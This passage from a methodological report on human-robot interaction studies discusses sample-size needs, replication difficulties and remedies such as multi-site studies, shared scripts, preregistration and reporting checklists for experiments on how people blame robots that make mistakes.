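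Existing studies fall far short of this. Splitting each Dutch sample in the Nao experiments between the guilty and the matter-of-fact robot gives about 53 people per group. A study of that size would have about a 15 percent chance of detecting that an effect of half a standard deviation had halved in the laboratory, and only about a 44 percent chance of detecting that it had vanished.

About 1,000 of the 2,000 participants would have to meet the robot. If each session took half an hour, including the time to reset the room, one robot would be busy for 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. Text vignettes are much easier to run, so it makes sense to have more people read them. With 1,000 people in each text group, the study would have the same power with about 335 in each live group, or about 670 live sessions in total. Adding more readers helps less and less, and even with an unlimited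 number, the study would need about 250 people in each live group.

These figures apply when each person's rating is independent of everyone else's. A study in which people watch the robot in groups, as some of Ray's listeners did, needs more people.

### What makes live studies hard to repeat

A laboratory can repeat a vignette study by copying the text, but to repeat a live study it needs the same robot, which may be expensive or one of a kind, and software that still runs on it. Leichtmann and colleagues report that Ullman and colleagues and Strait and colleagues both stressed these difficulties. Often the only option is to use a different robot, which may itself be the reason for any change in the result.

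Operators make replication harder in a subtler way. Robovie's operator followed a script with branches and had to judge whether a student was still objecting or merely grumbling. A stricter operator in another laboratory might trigger the robot's denials less often, so the students there would be judging a politer robot. Mott and colleagues avoided this problem by having a laptop prompt each request, so the robot only had to answer the expected line. However, their participants could not argue back in any way that mattered, so this method would not suit an experiment like Robovie's.

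Technology can reduce some of this variation. *XR3* (2026) describes a platform for studying physical contact with robots. The participant wears a virtual reality headset and sees a virtual robot, while an operator in the same room controls its movements. The operator presses a foot pedal to play recorded speech, so the robot speaks each line the same way every time, though the operator still decides when to press the pedal. The setup would also let laboratories share a robot as software, but people may not blame a virtual robot as they would a physical one. Wijnen and colleagues (2020) repeated a study of a real robot in virtual reality and did not get the original result, though with only 38 participants they could easily have missed it.

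The passage of time also makes replication harder. The students who met Robovie before 2012 had probably never talked to a machine that answered sensibly. Leichtmann and colleagues warn that results from people meeting a robot for the first time may not hold once robots are common. Even if a laboratory repeated the scavenger hunt exactly today, many of its participants would be used to chatbots that make mistakes and apologize.

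### Remedies and what each would fix

Several laboratories working together could recruit the 670 to 1,000 live participants that one could not. Strait and colleagues provide a small model for this, having shared their hardware requirements, physical setup and analysis code so that each site could build the same experiment. To compare formats, every site would have to run all four groups, because if one laboratory ran the live sessions and another ran the text version, any difference between their participants would look like an effect of format.

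Sharing scripts makes the robot's behavior the same at each site and lets others check what participants heard. Robovie's researchers published theirs, and Mott and colleagues put their full script in a public repository. A useful script for a blame study would include the robot's lines and the operator's decision rules, such as how many seconds of silence count as acceptance and what to do when a player walks out. Session recordings would show whether operators followed the rules.

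Standardizing everything has a drawback. Fischer (2020), in *Effect confirmed, patient dead*, a commentary on a well-known guide to experiments with robots, objects to treating such a guide as instructions for research on human-robot interaction in general. The objection has some force here. If the robot must give the same three answers whatever the player says, researchers at ten sites may get a precise estimate of blame that applies only to robots that don't respond to what people say.

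Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, sample size and planned analysis before collecting data. It prevents researchers from trying several analyses and reporting only the one that worked. In blame research, the most important decision to fix in advance may be whether to count people who refuse to blame a machine. Researchers should also decide beforehand how to treat participants in live interactions who never noticed the robot's error. Preregistration doesn't make up for a small sample, but it makes a null result from a large sample more believable.

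Randomly assigning participants from a single pool to each format would fix the main weakness of the existing comparisons. Everyone would agree to come to the laboratory, and a computer would assign them on arrival either to read about the miscount or to play the game. The readers and players would then differ in age, nationality and opinions of robots only by chance. Assigning people earlier could make the groups differ, because those who expect to meet a robot may be more or less likely to turn up than those who expect a questionnaire. But this procedure also takes the readers out of their homes and away from the anonymity of an online survey. A third group, drawn at random from the same pool and answering online, would show whether that changes their answers.

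Fuller reporting is the easiest remedy, and it would have supplied the laboratory blame average missing from the Nao paper. Researchers often report studies incompletely, even in leading venues, according to *The RUSH Checklist*, a reporting guide developed with 34 experts. In *Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting?*, Holthaus, Rossi and colleagues (2025) propose a standard form, which seven researchers reviewed and found valuable. Under another guide, *Checklist to systematically report user studies with robots*, researchers should state how they chose the sample size, whether participants met the robot or saw a video, and how far the robot acted by itself.

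In May 2026, Bagchi (2026) asked in *Call for Reviewers* for comments on a draft of a broader standard for designing, running and reporting studies of people with robots. The draft was 65 to 70 pages long, and volunteers planned to submit it that year to the engineering association IEEE.
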